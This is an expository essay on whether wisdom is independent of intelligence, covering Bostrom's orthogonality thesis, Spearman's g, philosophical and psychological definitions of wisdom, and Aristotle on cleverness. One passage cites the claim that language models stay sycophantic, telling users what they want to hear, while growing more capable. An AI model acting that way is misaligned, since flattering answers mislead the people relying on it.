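# Wisdom and Intelligence: Whether They Are Independent, and Whether Wisdom Divides into Separate Capacities

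## What it means to say that wisdom is independent of intelligence

People commonly distinguish wisdom from intelligence. They talk of brilliant scientists who ruin their families and finances, and of grandparents with little schooling whose advice everyone seeks. Some writers, many of them concerned with artificial intelligence (AI), make the general claim that wisdom is independent of intelligence, or "orthogonal" to it, so that a person or a machine could have a great deal of one and little of the other. Their critics reply that wisdom requires high intelligence plus something more, such as empathy or good values. Others think the word "wisdom" is too vague for the question to have an answer.

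Psychologists who build tests of wisdom need to know whether those tests measure anything that intelligence tests don't. People who build AI systems want to know whether more capable systems will also be wiser. The answers depend on which of the several senses of "intelligence" and "independent" we use.

### Two senses of intelligence

The wide sense comes from research on AI. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that Legg and Hutter examined more than 70 earlier definitions, and it places theirs among the closest to a consensus. They link intelligence to success because the intelligence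 of an agent with no objective would have no observable consequences. The agent must also succeed in situations that nobody could fully anticipate, which rules out a device built for one fixed and known setting. Some of the definitions that Legg and Hutter sampled in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) add that the agent must manage with limited time and knowledge. None of these definitions requires the goals to be good.

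The tested sense of intelligence is older and comes from psychology. Charles Spearman noticed from school grades that children who did well at one mental task tended to do well at others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts that researchers have since found this pattern, called the "positive manifold", in many cultures and populations. Spearman devised factor analysis, a method for tracing the sources of variation in a set of test scores. *To What Extent Is General Intelligence Relevant to Causal Reasoning?* describes how he used it to find specific factors and a general factor, which he named *g*. Intelligence in the tested sense is this general factor, the common element in people's performance on mental tests.

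Below *g*, psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which is reasoning on new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge and vocabulary built up over time. *Cognitive and Affective-Emotional Factors in Math Achievement*, a study of children in Japan, measured crystallized intelligence by asking the children to define words and explain how pairs such as a poet and a painter are alike. It measured fluid intelligence with timed series, matrices and other nonverbal puzzles. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* reports that Raymond Cattell, who introduced the distinction, held that fluid intelligence rises until young adulthood, levels off and then declines, while crystallized intelligence can keep growing well into adult life. If wisdom comes with age, it should therefore be more closely related to crystallized than to fluid intelligence,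 and it might be independent of one but not the other.

The choice between the wide and the tested sense of intelligence matters even more. Reading other people's motives, foreseeing trouble and knowing when to wait all help an agent reach its goals in many settings, so they count as intelligence in the wide sense, though matrix puzzles test very little of them. Much of what people call wisdom is therefore part of intelligence in the wide sense by definition, and the rest mostly concerns which goals the agent has.

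### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The word "orthogonal", which is used often in this debate, comes from a thesis about goals. In geometry, orthogonal lines meet at a right angle. North–south and east–west lines on a map are orthogonal, and a walker can go any distance north without going any distance east. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any degree of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi without end.

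Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to the wide sense. His basic argument is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. He allows that some combinations of intelligence and goals may not be possible. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

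Bostrom argues that an agent could be very intelligent without discovering what is good or being moved to act on it. He cites David Hume's view that beliefs motivate only when joined with a desire, but his thesis does not depend on it. Even if beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs about what is good. And even if there are objective moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, Bostrom argues, an agent could plan impeccably and still lack the faculty for grasping them.

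Bostrom does not call that missing faculty wisdom, though one reasonably could. His argument requires only that planning skill be possible without it. Wisdom is not part of the thesis, but the word appears in the paper's conclusion, where Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the final values that people associate with wisdom, including benevolent concern for others, humility and scientific curiosity.

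The thesis is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns which agents could exist, not which ones are common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, states it the same way and adds a stronger version, which says that creating an intelligent agent with a strange goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself. He imagines aliens offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people go from this claim about what is possible to the much bolder claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship in practice. The picture of the graph may encourage this. A chart of people's height against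 their weight also has axes at right angles, and any point on it is conceivable, yet the actual points cluster along a diagonal.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the thesis for large language models because they learn human values along with human knowledge from text that people wrote. If this is right, capability and human-like values will tend to occur together in systems built this way, which is compatible with Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle. Heylighen also argues, more radically, that an intelligence without values could not tell what is relevant and would face more possibilities than any computer could search. This argument does threaten Bostrom's claim, but it seems to have less force against an agent that relies on rough estimates of what serves its goal, as people do.

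### How the word passed to wisdom

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary, connected Bostrom's thesis with wisdom. It observed that if intelligence is means-end reasoning, there is no guarantee that wisdom and benevolence come with it, though we like to think they do. One definition in later writing on AI safety is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and wisdom is having good goals. Under that definition, if we replace "final goals" with "good goals" in Bostrom's thesis, it becomes a thesis about wisdom.

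Whether wisdom is independent of intelligence depends almost entirely on how wisdom is defined. A fuller definition also includes choosing good subgoals, meaning intermediate aims that contribute well to the final one. But choosing good subgoals is planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Under that definition, an agent with admirable final goals and poor planning skills would be unwise, and wisdom would no longer be independent of intelligence.

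Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, explicitly extends the orthogonality thesis to wisdom: "If intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false." For Chang, intelligence means optimizing for a given goal, while wisdom means questioning whether anyone should optimize for that goal at all, given how far ahead the consequences reach, whom they affect and which of them can't be undone. He contrasts this with what he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, the view that enough intelligence produces wisdom, since a very intelligent agent would look far ahead and avoid irreversible losses in order to get whatever it wanted. Chang's inference holds if wisdom includes having decent final goals. If wisdom meant only farsighted pursuit of one's own ends, great intelligence could produce it without contradicting Bostrom's thesis.

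The fact that intelligence can exist without wisdom also does not show that wisdom can exist without intelligence. As an example of wisdom without intelligence, Chang offers Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens and so needed no further deliberation once they sang. But Odysseus had to foresee his own weakness to give that order. Although the story is good evidence that a wise arrangement can outlast the thinking behind it, it is poor evidence that the arrangement could exist without that thinking. Chang grants that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence is not sharp.

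Chris Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, argues more directly that wisdom may need little intelligence. The essay, which won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, takes its title from the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI system keeps improving itself. Leong proposes a similar spiral of growing wisdom, preferably in a combined system of people and AIs, and thinks that fairly weak AI models might suffice. Leong appeals to experience, arguing that the wisest people we know do not all have massive cognitive "firepower".

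Leong concedes in a footnote that o1, an OpenAI model that gained ability by computing for longer before it answered, makes the idea less likely. The appeal to experience is also weak support. It suggests that wisdom does not take exceptional mental power, but these wise acquaintances presumably all have the ordinary power of a healthy adult, so it does not show whether wisdom takes that much. And because people are part of the system Leong has in mind, their intelligence would help to make up for what the models lack. "Firepower" is also closer to fluid intelligence than to intelligence in the wide sense, so Leong is separating good judgement from raw mental power, while Bostrom separates planning skill from goals.

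### Four senses of independence

The objection to this view is that wisdom requires high intelligence together with empathy or good values, so nobody can be wise without being intelligent, and wisdom cannot be independent of intelligence. Even writers who stress the contrast between the two mention similar ingredients. Pathak, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes intelligence as a generator of logic and wisdom as a generator of ethics, and thinks that a wise machine would need something with the effects of empathy.

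Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "independent" means. The word could mean at least four things, and the example of height and basketball skill shows how they differ.

- Independence in meaning: a person can have one quality without the other and no contradiction arises. "A short man who plays superbly" is a perfectly coherent description.
- Independence in correlation: within some group, knowing how people stand on one quality is no help in predicting how they stand on the other. Height and basketball skill presumably fail this test in the population at large, where taller people have an advantage.
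- Independence in necessity: neither quality requires the other. Plenty of tall people play badly, and Muggsy Bogues had a long career in the American professional league at 1.60 metres.
- Independence in change: it is possible to alter one quality and leave the other where it was. A year of coaching improves a player's shooting and adds nothing to the player's height.

Independence in meaning is the easiest of these to establish, because it depends only on how the terms are defined. The competition that Leong entered described wisdom as thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. Another entry, *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, objects that this is too close to plain good thinking. Under such a definition, wisdom overlaps with intelligence in the wide sense, regardless of any evidence about wise people.

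"Orthogonal" also has a geometric meaning for correlations, which adds to the confusion over the word. A correlation is a number *r* between −1 and 1. If we list how far each person's height is above or below the average, and do the same for skill, we can treat the two lists as arrows in a space with one dimension for each person. Then *r* is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and zero to a right angle. Uncorrelated quantities are therefore literally orthogonal, but this is a fact about a particular group of people, whereas Bostrom's right angle belongs to a chart of all possible agents.

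Two qualities can correlate and still change separately, as the Flynn effect shows. This is the rise in average intelligence test scores from one generation to the next. Fluid and crystallized intelligence both belong under *g*, yet fluid scores have tended to rise more, according to *To g or Not to g?*. Researchers dispute whether this means that intelligence itself has risen, and a difference between generations does not prove that a training course could raise one ability more than the other in one person.

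One quality can be necessary for another and still show no correlation with it. If nobody under 1.50 metres could play professional basketball, height might still be almost unrelated to how well professionals play, because the shorter ones would mostly be there thanks to some exceptional gift. A researcher who measured only professionals could conclude that height does not matter. Anyone who looks for a link between wisdom and intelligence among university students runs the same risk.

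Whether wisdom requires intelligence can also depend on how much wisdom is meant. In *Is It Worth Being Wise?*, Paul Graham notes that nearly anyone can learn to swim well, but an Olympic swimmer needs a certain body type. He associates wisdom with choosing well on average, which he thinks depends mostly on experience, and intelligence with occasional exceptional performance, which he thinks takes rare innate qualities. If he is right, modest intelligence might be enough for ordinary good sense, even if only brilliant people can solve some problems.

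Finally, one quality may be able to change without affecting a second, even though changes in the second affect the first. Coaching can improve a teenager's play without changing their height, but growing ten centimetres may well improve their play. Chang notes that language models have become far more capable in three years, while sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has persisted. This is some evidence that gains in intelligence do not automatically bring wisdom, but it is not evidence about whether wisdom could grow while intelligence stayed the same.

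The objection is only that wisdom requires intelligence. Its defenders can accept all of Bostrom's thesis. They would agree that a machine that cares only about paperclips is unwise, however intelligent it is, because it lacks the values wisdom requires. They can also accept that wisdom might grow while intelligence stays the same, provided the person already has enough intelligence. Their disagreement is with Leong, about how much intelligence is enough.

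## Why wisdom is hard to define

People who disagree about how much intelligence wisdom requires often mean different things by "wisdom". Neither philosophers nor psychologists have agreed on a definition, and the main candidates differ greatly on the mental qualities a person needs to count as wise. Each also seems to be wrong about at least one case.

### Definitions from philosophy

One of the oldest views is that wisdom is knowing the limits of one's knowledge. It goes back to Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates tells his judges that the oracle at Delphi had declared nobody wiser than he was. Socrates was puzzled, since he didn't think he knew anything worthwhile, so he questioned politicians, poets and craftsmen who claimed to be wise. All of them knew less than they claimed, even the craftsmen, who knew their crafts but thought they knew a great deal about other things too.

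The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom* considers several definitions drawn from this story. The simplest is that people are wise if and only if they believe they are not wise. This is clearly false, because many people correctly believe they aren't wise. A more plausible definition is that wise people believe they know something when, and only when, they know it. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, objects to this definition with the example of a woman who knows barely enough to get by and knows exactly how little that is. She meets the definition but needn't be wise. Learning a huge stock of trivial facts, such as the distance between every two grains of sand on earth, would not make her wise either.

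Swartwood and Tiberius, in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, point out that Socrates valued this awareness of ignorance because it drives people to seek a deeper understanding of how to live. Someone who knows that he is ignorant of the most important things, and doesn't care, would hardly be wise. On that reading, humility is a step towards wisdom, and we still need to know what else wisdom requires. If wisdom were only humility, it would need little intelligence, though judging one's own ignorance accurately presumably takes some.

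Other philosophers think that wisdom is deep knowledge. Aristotle called one kind of wisdom *sophia*, or theoretical wisdom, which is knowledge of the most fundamental truths about the world. He contrasted it with *phronesis*, which combines good ends with good judgement about how to live. He thought Thales and Anaxagoras had *sophia* without *phronesis*, because they knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was to their own advantage.

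Whitcomb defends a modern version, in which theoretical wisdom is knowledge of the basic principles that explain everything else in some field. He asks us to compare two people, A and B, who know equally well how to live. A also has all the best scientific and philosophical knowledge, and B has almost none. Whitcomb thinks A is wiser but B is no more foolish, which is odd if foolishness is a lack of wisdom. He concludes that there are two kinds of wisdom, and that the word "foolish" makes us think of the practical kind. Baehr (2012), in *Two Types of Wisdom*, also separates practical from theoretical wisdom, after rejecting several simpler ways of distinguishing them. In a manuscript quoted in Grimm's *Wisdom* (2014), Baehr makes all wisdom relative to a field. To be wise about a field, a person must know what is basic in it, understand how everything else relates to the basics, be able to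 apply this understanding to new questions, and respond appropriately to the answers.

Wisdom is hard to define partly because a learned person can also be a fool. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, describes Glenda, who has mastered chemistry, physics, biology, psychology and mathematics. She is also casually cruel, helpless in any personal conflict, and convinced that the most minor academic achievement matters more than anything else. Whitcomb and Baehr can say that Glenda has one kind of wisdom and lacks the other. Grimm doesn't think this matches how people use the word. He cites a survey that asked North American students and adults to name very intelligent people and very wise people. They named Einstein, Hawking and Bill Gates as intelligent, and Gandhi, Socrates and the Buddha as wise. Only Oprah Winfrey appeared on both lists. Grimm also finds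 it natural to speak of a wise gardener but strange to call someone wise about mathematics. He thinks this is because we call for wisdom where there is no certainty and no formula.

The survey is good evidence that people distinguish wisdom from intelligence. It is weaker evidence that the two are separate in real people, because respondents were naming the most famous examples of each, and people who consider Socrates wise also consider him intelligent. If wisdom were deep understanding of subjects like physics, it would require high intelligence.

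Most philosophers who write about wisdom agree that it has something to do with knowing how to live well, and Grimm thinks this is its central meaning. He gives three necessary conditions for wisdom: knowing what is good or important for well-being, knowing where you stand in relation to it, and knowing a strategy for obtaining it. A man who rightly believes that a loving marriage is important but wrongly believes that he has one fails the second condition, and Grimm thinks he looks like a fool, even though he may know plenty about the good life.

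A newer survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), raises a problem about how detailed this knowledge has to be. Knowing how to open an airway in an emergency by piercing the neck could matter enormously for well-being, but it would be odd to say it makes anyone wiser. One possible reply is that wisdom is only knowledge of how to live in general. But then wise people would have less to offer someone with a particular problem, and helping with such problems is a large part of what we want wise people for.

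Philosophers also disagree about whether wise people must live well themselves, or even want to. Whitcomb imagines a sage whose life-saving medicine leaves him deeply depressed. He wants only to sit alone in a dark room, but he has kept all his knowledge and, with some prodding, still gives excellent advice. Whitcomb would call him wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia's older entry argues that a wise person would still value living well and try to get help, and that knowing how to live but refusing to try is too irrational to count as wisdom. Whitcomb's other example is Mephistopheles, the devil who gives Faust exactly the advice that will ruin him. Whitcomb infers that Mephistopheles must also know what would make Faust's life go well. This doesn't quite follow, since a poisoner can know what kills people without knowing much about medicine.

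Two parts of the definition, seeing one's own situation accurately and finding a strategy, belong to intelligence in the wide sense. Knowing what is worth having does not, at least if Bostrom is right that an agent could plan brilliantly for a worthless goal. *notes on wisdom*, a LessWrong essay, mentions that some writers treat this knowledge as something separate, called "conative wisdom".

The philosopher Sharon Ryan used to think that wisdom required knowledge, but came to think that rational belief was enough. A belief has to be true to count as knowledge, and a great deal of what Aristotle, Hypatia and Confucius had good reason to believe has turned out to be false. It seems harsh to strike them off the list of the wise for having lived too early. Under her Deep Rationality Theory, people are wise if and only if:

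- they have justified beliefs about a wide variety of valuable academic subjects
- they have justified beliefs about how to live rationally, in what they believe, in practical matters and in morals
- they are committed to living that way
- they have very few unjustified beliefs and are sensitive to their limitations.

Ryan accepts that a sage could be wise even while unknowingly living in a simulated world like the one in *The Matrix*. Grimm disagrees, arguing that Confucius in such a world would know that friendship is good but would mistake strings of computer code for friends, and so would be badly wrong about his own situation.

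Fileva and Tresan (2012), in *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*, object that hardly anyone but a polymath could meet Ryan's condition about academic subjects, which Gandhi apparently didn't meet. They also think someone could meet all of the conditions and still lack wisdom. Their example is a colonel with orders to send his troops up a hill. He justifiably believes both that the order is immoral and that disobeying it would bring disaster on himself and his family. Ryan answers that a wise colonel would have justified beliefs about which consideration matters more. Fileva and Tresan reply that this comes close to defining a wise person as someone who knows what it would be wise to do. They suspect that nobody can give an informative definition of wisdom that isn't circular.

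They suggest that wisdom is a capacity to judge, together with strengths of character such as courage. They describe the psychiatrist Leslie Farber, who was hosting a discussion group when an esteemed professor gave a lifeless talk about obligation and the good. Farber listened politely for about twenty minutes, cleared his throat, waved a hand, and then broke in to ask what the professor himself thought. Farber could not have known how many minutes to wait from any belief he held beforehand. The objection seems right, but it shows that Ryan's theory is incomplete rather than wrong.

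Ryan's theory makes wisdom depend on broad learning, which takes a fair amount of the intelligence that tests measure, especially crystallized intelligence. Fileva and Tresan don't require broad learning, but they write that "we have always known that wisdom depends on intelligence". They don't argue for this, and timing and nerve stand out more than intelligence in the story about Farber.

### Definitions from psychology

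Psychologists need definitions that they can turn into tests. Paul Baltes and his group in Berlin treated wisdom as a form of expertise. Baltes and Smith, in *Toward a psychology of wisdom and its ontogenesis* (1990), describe it as highly developed knowledge and judgement about the "fundamental pragmatics of life", by which they mean important but uncertain matters. Evidence-Based Wisdom's *The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm* (2015) gives an example of how the group measured it. A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. What should one, or she, consider and do? People think aloud about the problem for as long as they like, and trained raters score their answers on five criteria:

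- rich factual knowledge about life
- rich procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to deal with life's problems
- lifespan contextualism, which is seeing a problem in the light of a person's age, history and surroundings
- relativism of values, which is recognizing that people have different values and priorities
- recognizing and managing uncertainty.

A flat answer that fifteen is too young may be correct in nearly every case, but it shows little of what the raters look for. Someone giving a better answer might ask where the girl lives, whether she is ill or has lost her parents, what she hopes marriage will give her, and whether she could get it another way.

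A person could give the better answer and still be thoroughly unwise. A family therapist, for example, might talk sensitively about the girl and then go home and bully his own daughter. Ardelt (2004), in *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System*, argues that we should reserve the word "wisdom" for wise persons, and that the Berlin group mainly measured intellectual knowledge. Baltes and Kunzmann (2004), in *The Two Faces of Wisdom*, reply that there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom. Their own approach treats it as a theory of expert knowledge, judgement and advice, while another, closer to Asian philosophy, looks at how people realize it in everyday life. This is a reasonable defence of their research, but it implies that a person can score highly without being wise in every sense. If wisdom is expert knowledge, we should expect it to correlate more with crystallized than with fluid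 intelligence, and a test that asks people to talk at length may also favour those with a good vocabulary.

In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, wisdom depends more on what people use their knowledge for. Sternberg defined wisdom in 1998 as "the application of tacit knowledge as mediated by values" to achieve a common good. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up from experience and often can't put into words. Wise people balance interests, including their own, other people's and the wider community's, over the short and long term.

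It isn't obvious whose good counts as the common good. An adviser to a crime syndicate who keeps the peace between rival families uses a lot of tacit knowledge to balance their interests, and everyone in the families benefits. Sternberg's mention of values would presumably exclude him, but then the definition depends on which values count. Grimm is puzzled that the definition includes the common good at all, since Sternberg asserts this without explaining why. He thinks it makes sense if wise people know what is really important, and if other people's welfare is part of what is important. Tacit knowledge and skill at balancing interests are both part of intelligence in the wide sense, so an intelligent person who doesn't care about the common good would have both and still not be wise.

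In 2020, researchers led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann tried to find common ground. Their Common Wisdom Model treats wisdom as a set of thinking skills grounded in moral aims. The article on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the central skill as "perspectival metacognition", the ability to monitor and control one's thinking in complex and ambiguous situations. This includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and looking at a question from several points of view.

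A person could do all this with the best of motives and still be unable to decide anything, as the colonel might even if he saw every side of the question. Followers of Aristotle regarded the model as only a first step. They objected that psychologists had blurred his distinctions among theoretical wisdom, practical wisdom and cleverness, by which he meant skill at reaching any goal, good or bad. The encyclopedia article also lists open questions, including whether empathy is part of wisdom or separate from it, and whether wisdom belongs to persons alone or to persons together with their surroundings. If the model is right, people could be intelligent without being wise because they lack the moral aims or the habit of checking their own thinking. It would be harder to be wise without being intelligent, since checking one's own thinking is a mental ability.

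### Definitions from the debate on AI

The competition on automating wisdom and philosophy defined wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* associates this definition with generals, central planners and logistics experts, who reason carefully towards whatever objective they have. A staff officer who plans an unjust invasion without making a serious mistake seems to satisfy it. We could reply that the invasion is itself a large-scale error, and the organizers may well have meant that. But in that case, recognizing errors requires knowing what matters, which the definition leaves out.

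The essay proposes instead that wisdom is "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has one part that was trained on vast numbers of games and picks out promising moves almost instantly, and another that searches through the ways the game might continue. The essay likens wisdom to the first part and being "smart" to the second. A human example of wisdom would be experienced firefighters who sense that a building is dangerous without knowing how they know. Because such judgements are hard to check, the essay concludes that we should prefer early advanced AI systems to be smart and transparent rather than wise.

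This view sets wisdom apart, but it makes Socrates, who spent his life demanding reasons, a strange example of a wise man. People also expect the wise to give advice, and advice is often hard to follow without an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's newer survey, Swartwood also compares wisdom to the expertise of firefighters, but he includes their deliberation in that expertise as well as their intuition.

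If wisdom is intuition, it could grow separately from careful reasoning. AlphaGo's designers could let it search for longer without changing the neural network that suggests promising moves. But the search and the network both help the program win, so both belong to intelligence in the broad sense. Defining wisdom as intuition therefore separates it from careful reasoning but not from intelligence as a whole.

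### Why the definitions disagree

Wisdom is hard to define partly because we call people, actions and advice wise. A person can give wise advice and ignore it, or do one wise thing in a foolish life. The argument over the depressed sage may be largely about this difference, since everybody agrees that his advice is good but not that giving it makes him wise. The same may be true of Ardelt's dispute with the Berlin group, who scored people's answers rather than their lives. A comparison that Grimm borrows from Aristotle may help. We call soup and exercise healthy, as well as people, but only because they contribute to people's health. Wise advice may plausibly be the kind of advice a wise person would give, but that doesn't tell us what a wise person is.

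Wisdom is also hard to define because calling someone wise praises them as well as describing them, whereas calling someone an introvert only describes them. Swartwood points out that it would be very strange to say, "My mother is wise, but I don't think being like that is good." Swartwood and Tiberius draw on David Hume's argument that facts about how things are can't imply how they ought to be unless we add a premise about what ought to be. A psychologist can show that certain people see many perspectives and regulate their emotions well, but can't show by measurement alone that people ought to be this way. Letting each culture decide doesn't solve the problem, because a culture that admired slavery would then be right about who was wise.

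People who agree on all the facts about a person can disagree about whether the person is wise. The naturalist Jane Goodall, whom Grimm quotes, thought modern people had lost wisdom because they no longer ask how a decision will affect people seven generations ahead. Someone who thought we owe much less to distant descendants would find nothing unwise in the same behaviour.

Ordinary people also differ in what they mean by wisdom. Glück and Bluck (2011), in *Laypeople's conceptions of wisdom and its development*, analysed questionnaires from 1,955 readers of the German magazine *GEO*, who rated how important eight characteristics were to wisdom. Statistical clustering sorted the readers into two groups by their patterns of answers. The first group, 37.9% of the readers, mostly stressed knowledge, life experience and the ability to grasp complexity. The other 62.1% valued these just as much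 but gave far more weight than the first group to empathy and concern for others. Glück and Bluck call the first view the cognitive conception of wisdom and the second the integrative conception.

Among readers aged 11 to 20, 68% held the cognitive conception, compared with about half of those in their twenties and 35% of older readers. Men held it slightly more often than women (40.9% against 35.3%). Glück and Bluck suspect that the age difference arises because people learn the importance of feelings as they start careers and families, although they can't rule out a difference between generations. The readers were highly educated and had chosen to send in a questionnaire about wisdom, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people. Both groups thought that knowledge and experience were central to wisdom, but they disagreed about how much else it requires. This disagreement matters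 for whether wisdom is independent of intelligence, because an intelligent person can have little empathy, and so the integrative conception allows more ways to be intelligent without being wise.

### Whether something so ill-defined can be measured

Some people conclude that the question is hopeless. In an online debate about quantifying wisdom, one participant asked how anyone could measure an arbitrary agent's wisdom independently of its intelligence. The participant compared wisdom to art, which people also say they recognize when they see it, and said it would be silly to define art as whatever one personally likes and then start measuring it. Others replied that intelligence is just as ill-defined, and that people who define it as "optimization power" are only following a local convention. The sceptic agreed, but thought this made the problem worse because two vague things are even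 harder to separate.

Vagueness alone does not prevent measurement, though the sceptic is right that a definition chosen at will proves little. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man bald or how much money makes him rich, but we could easily find out whether bald men tend to be richer by comparing hair counts with bank balances. In the same way, a psychologist can score people's answers about the 15-year-old, give the same people matrix puzzles and calculate the correlation, without drawing a sharp boundary between wisdom and intelligence.

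"Wisdom" has several meanings, which is a harder problem than its vagueness. The Berlin scores measure expert knowledge of life, so a correlation between them and the puzzles may not apply to the people Ardelt calls wise. Psychologists never agreed on a definition of intelligence either, but scores on different intelligence tests correlate positively (the "positive manifold"), which gave them some reason to think that the tests had something in common. Tests of wisdom correlate only weakly with one another. Researchers can therefore measure wisdom apart from intelligence under only one definition at a time, and a result found under one may not hold under another.

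The table gives the main definitions, with what each would imply if it were correct.

| Wisdom is… | Implication for its independence from intelligence |
|---|---|
| Humility or accuracy about one's own knowledge | Wisdom needs little intelligence, and a very intelligent person can lack it |
| Deep understanding of a field (Whitcomb's and Baehr's theoretical wisdom) | Wisdom needs high intelligence |
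| Knowing how to live well (Grimm) | Wisdom needs enough intelligence to judge one's situation and find a strategy, but planning skill is not enough |
| Deep rationality (Ryan) | Wisdom needs enough intelligence for broad learning, and also a commitment to living rationally |
| Expert knowledge about life (Baltes and Smith) | Wisdom probably correlates with crystallized intelligence |
| Tacit knowledge used for a common good (Sternberg) | Wisdom needs some intelligence in the wide sense, but an intelligent person with other goals lacks it |
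| Thinking skills grounded in moral aims (the Common Wisdom Model) | Wisdom needs control over one's own thinking, but an intelligent person may lack the moral aims |
| Thinking and planning that avoid large-scale errors | Wisdom is part of intelligence in the wide sense, so the two are not independent in meaning |
| Good intuition about important topics | Wisdom can change separately from careful reasoning, but it is still part of intelligence in the wide sense |

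## The argument that wisdom needs intelligence and good ends together

Several of these definitions make wisdom a combination of skill at thinking and the right aims. Critics of the claim that wisdom is independent of intelligence rely on the same idea. We can set out their argument in four steps:

1. To act wisely is to pursue good ends by suitable means.
2. In hard cases, finding suitable means takes intelligence.
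3. Having good ends, and recognizing them in a particular situation, takes empathy or an understanding of ethics.
4. Therefore wisdom takes both intelligence and empathy or ethical understanding.

Suppose a mining company offers to buy a village's common land. A headman who understands the contract perfectly but cares only about his own commission will choose badly for the village. So will one who cares about everybody but doesn't notice that the contract also gives the company the water rights.

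The first premise is about pursuing good ends rather than reaching them, because luck can affect the outcome. Whitcomb points out that a wise person might see all their choices end in tragedy through no fault of their own. Luck can also make a foolish choice turn out well. If the headman turns the company down because he dislikes the salesman's hat, he hasn't acted wisely, even if his refusal saves the village.

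Whitcomb rejects part of the argument, but he accepts something close to the first premise. Knowing how to live well requires knowing both what is worth wanting and how to get it.

### Aristotle on cleverness

The argument is old. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a faculty called cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise when the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, differs from cleverness, but Aristotle says that it "does not exist without this faculty", which is close to the second premise.

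He then argues that practical wisdom also requires goodness. Virtue gives people the right goals, and practical wisdom lets them find suitable ways to reach them. Aristotle denies that a wicked person can have the second without the first, because reasoning about what to do starts from a belief about what is best, and he thinks only a good person sees what is best. Wickedness makes people mistaken about this starting point. On this view the greedy headman not only wants his commission but believes that it matters most, and all his careful reasoning about the contract begins from that mistake. Aristotle allows that a clever bad man may deliberate correctly, in the sense that he gets what he set out to get, but what he gets is "a great evil".

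Goodness needs practical wisdom in turn. Children and animals can be naturally brave or gentle, but Aristotle compares such qualities without reason to a strong body that stumbles badly because it cannot see. A naturally generous man with no judgement might give his savings to a swindler. The relation between goodness and wisdom looks circular, since people apparently need each one before they can acquire the other. Aristotle seems to answer that we start with natural good qualities, which become virtue in the strict sense as we acquire reason.

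Aristotle also concludes that anyone with practical wisdom has all the other virtues. This is much stronger than the modern argument requires, and it is hard to believe, because it implies that a woman whose judgement everyone rightly trusts isn't wise if she loses her temper in traffic. Critics can drop this conclusion and keep the rest. The claim that wickedness blinds people matters more to them. It is often plausible, because people who profit from a practice tend to persuade themselves that it is harmless, but Aristotle gives no reason to think this always happens.

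Ordinary English fits fairly well with the view that wisdom needs both intelligence and good ends. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that we would not call even the most accomplished swindler wise, though we would readily call him clever. We call someone who skilfully pursues his own ambition "worldly-wise", but not wise without qualification.

### Why the argument is compatible with Bostrom's thesis

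Suppose Bostrom is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the four-step argument is also right, the wise agents are those with both high intelligence and good goals. Wisdom would then depend on both, even though intelligence and the goodness of an agent's goals are independent of each other.

Suppose that people are spread evenly over the chart, that both scales run from 0 to 1, and that a person is wise if they score above 0.8 on both. Then 4% of people are wise, including 20% of those who score above 0.8 in intelligence and none of the rest. Finding out that someone is highly intelligent makes it five times as likely that they are wise, even though intelligence and goals are independent in this example. Still, four out of five highly intelligent people are unwise, which is all that Bostrom's thesis would lead us to expect.

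Even when wisdom is defined as having good goals, it requires intelligence if those goals include subgoals. A mayor who wants to end hunger in her town might hand out so much free imported grain that the local farmers go bankrupt. Her final goal is admirable, but she lacks the foresight to choose a good subgoal.

### Wise people of modest intellect

In the wide sense, "intelligence" means the ability to reach goals, so the second premise is true almost by definition. The premise is substantive only if "intelligence" is meant in the tested sense, and then there are some apparent counterexamples.

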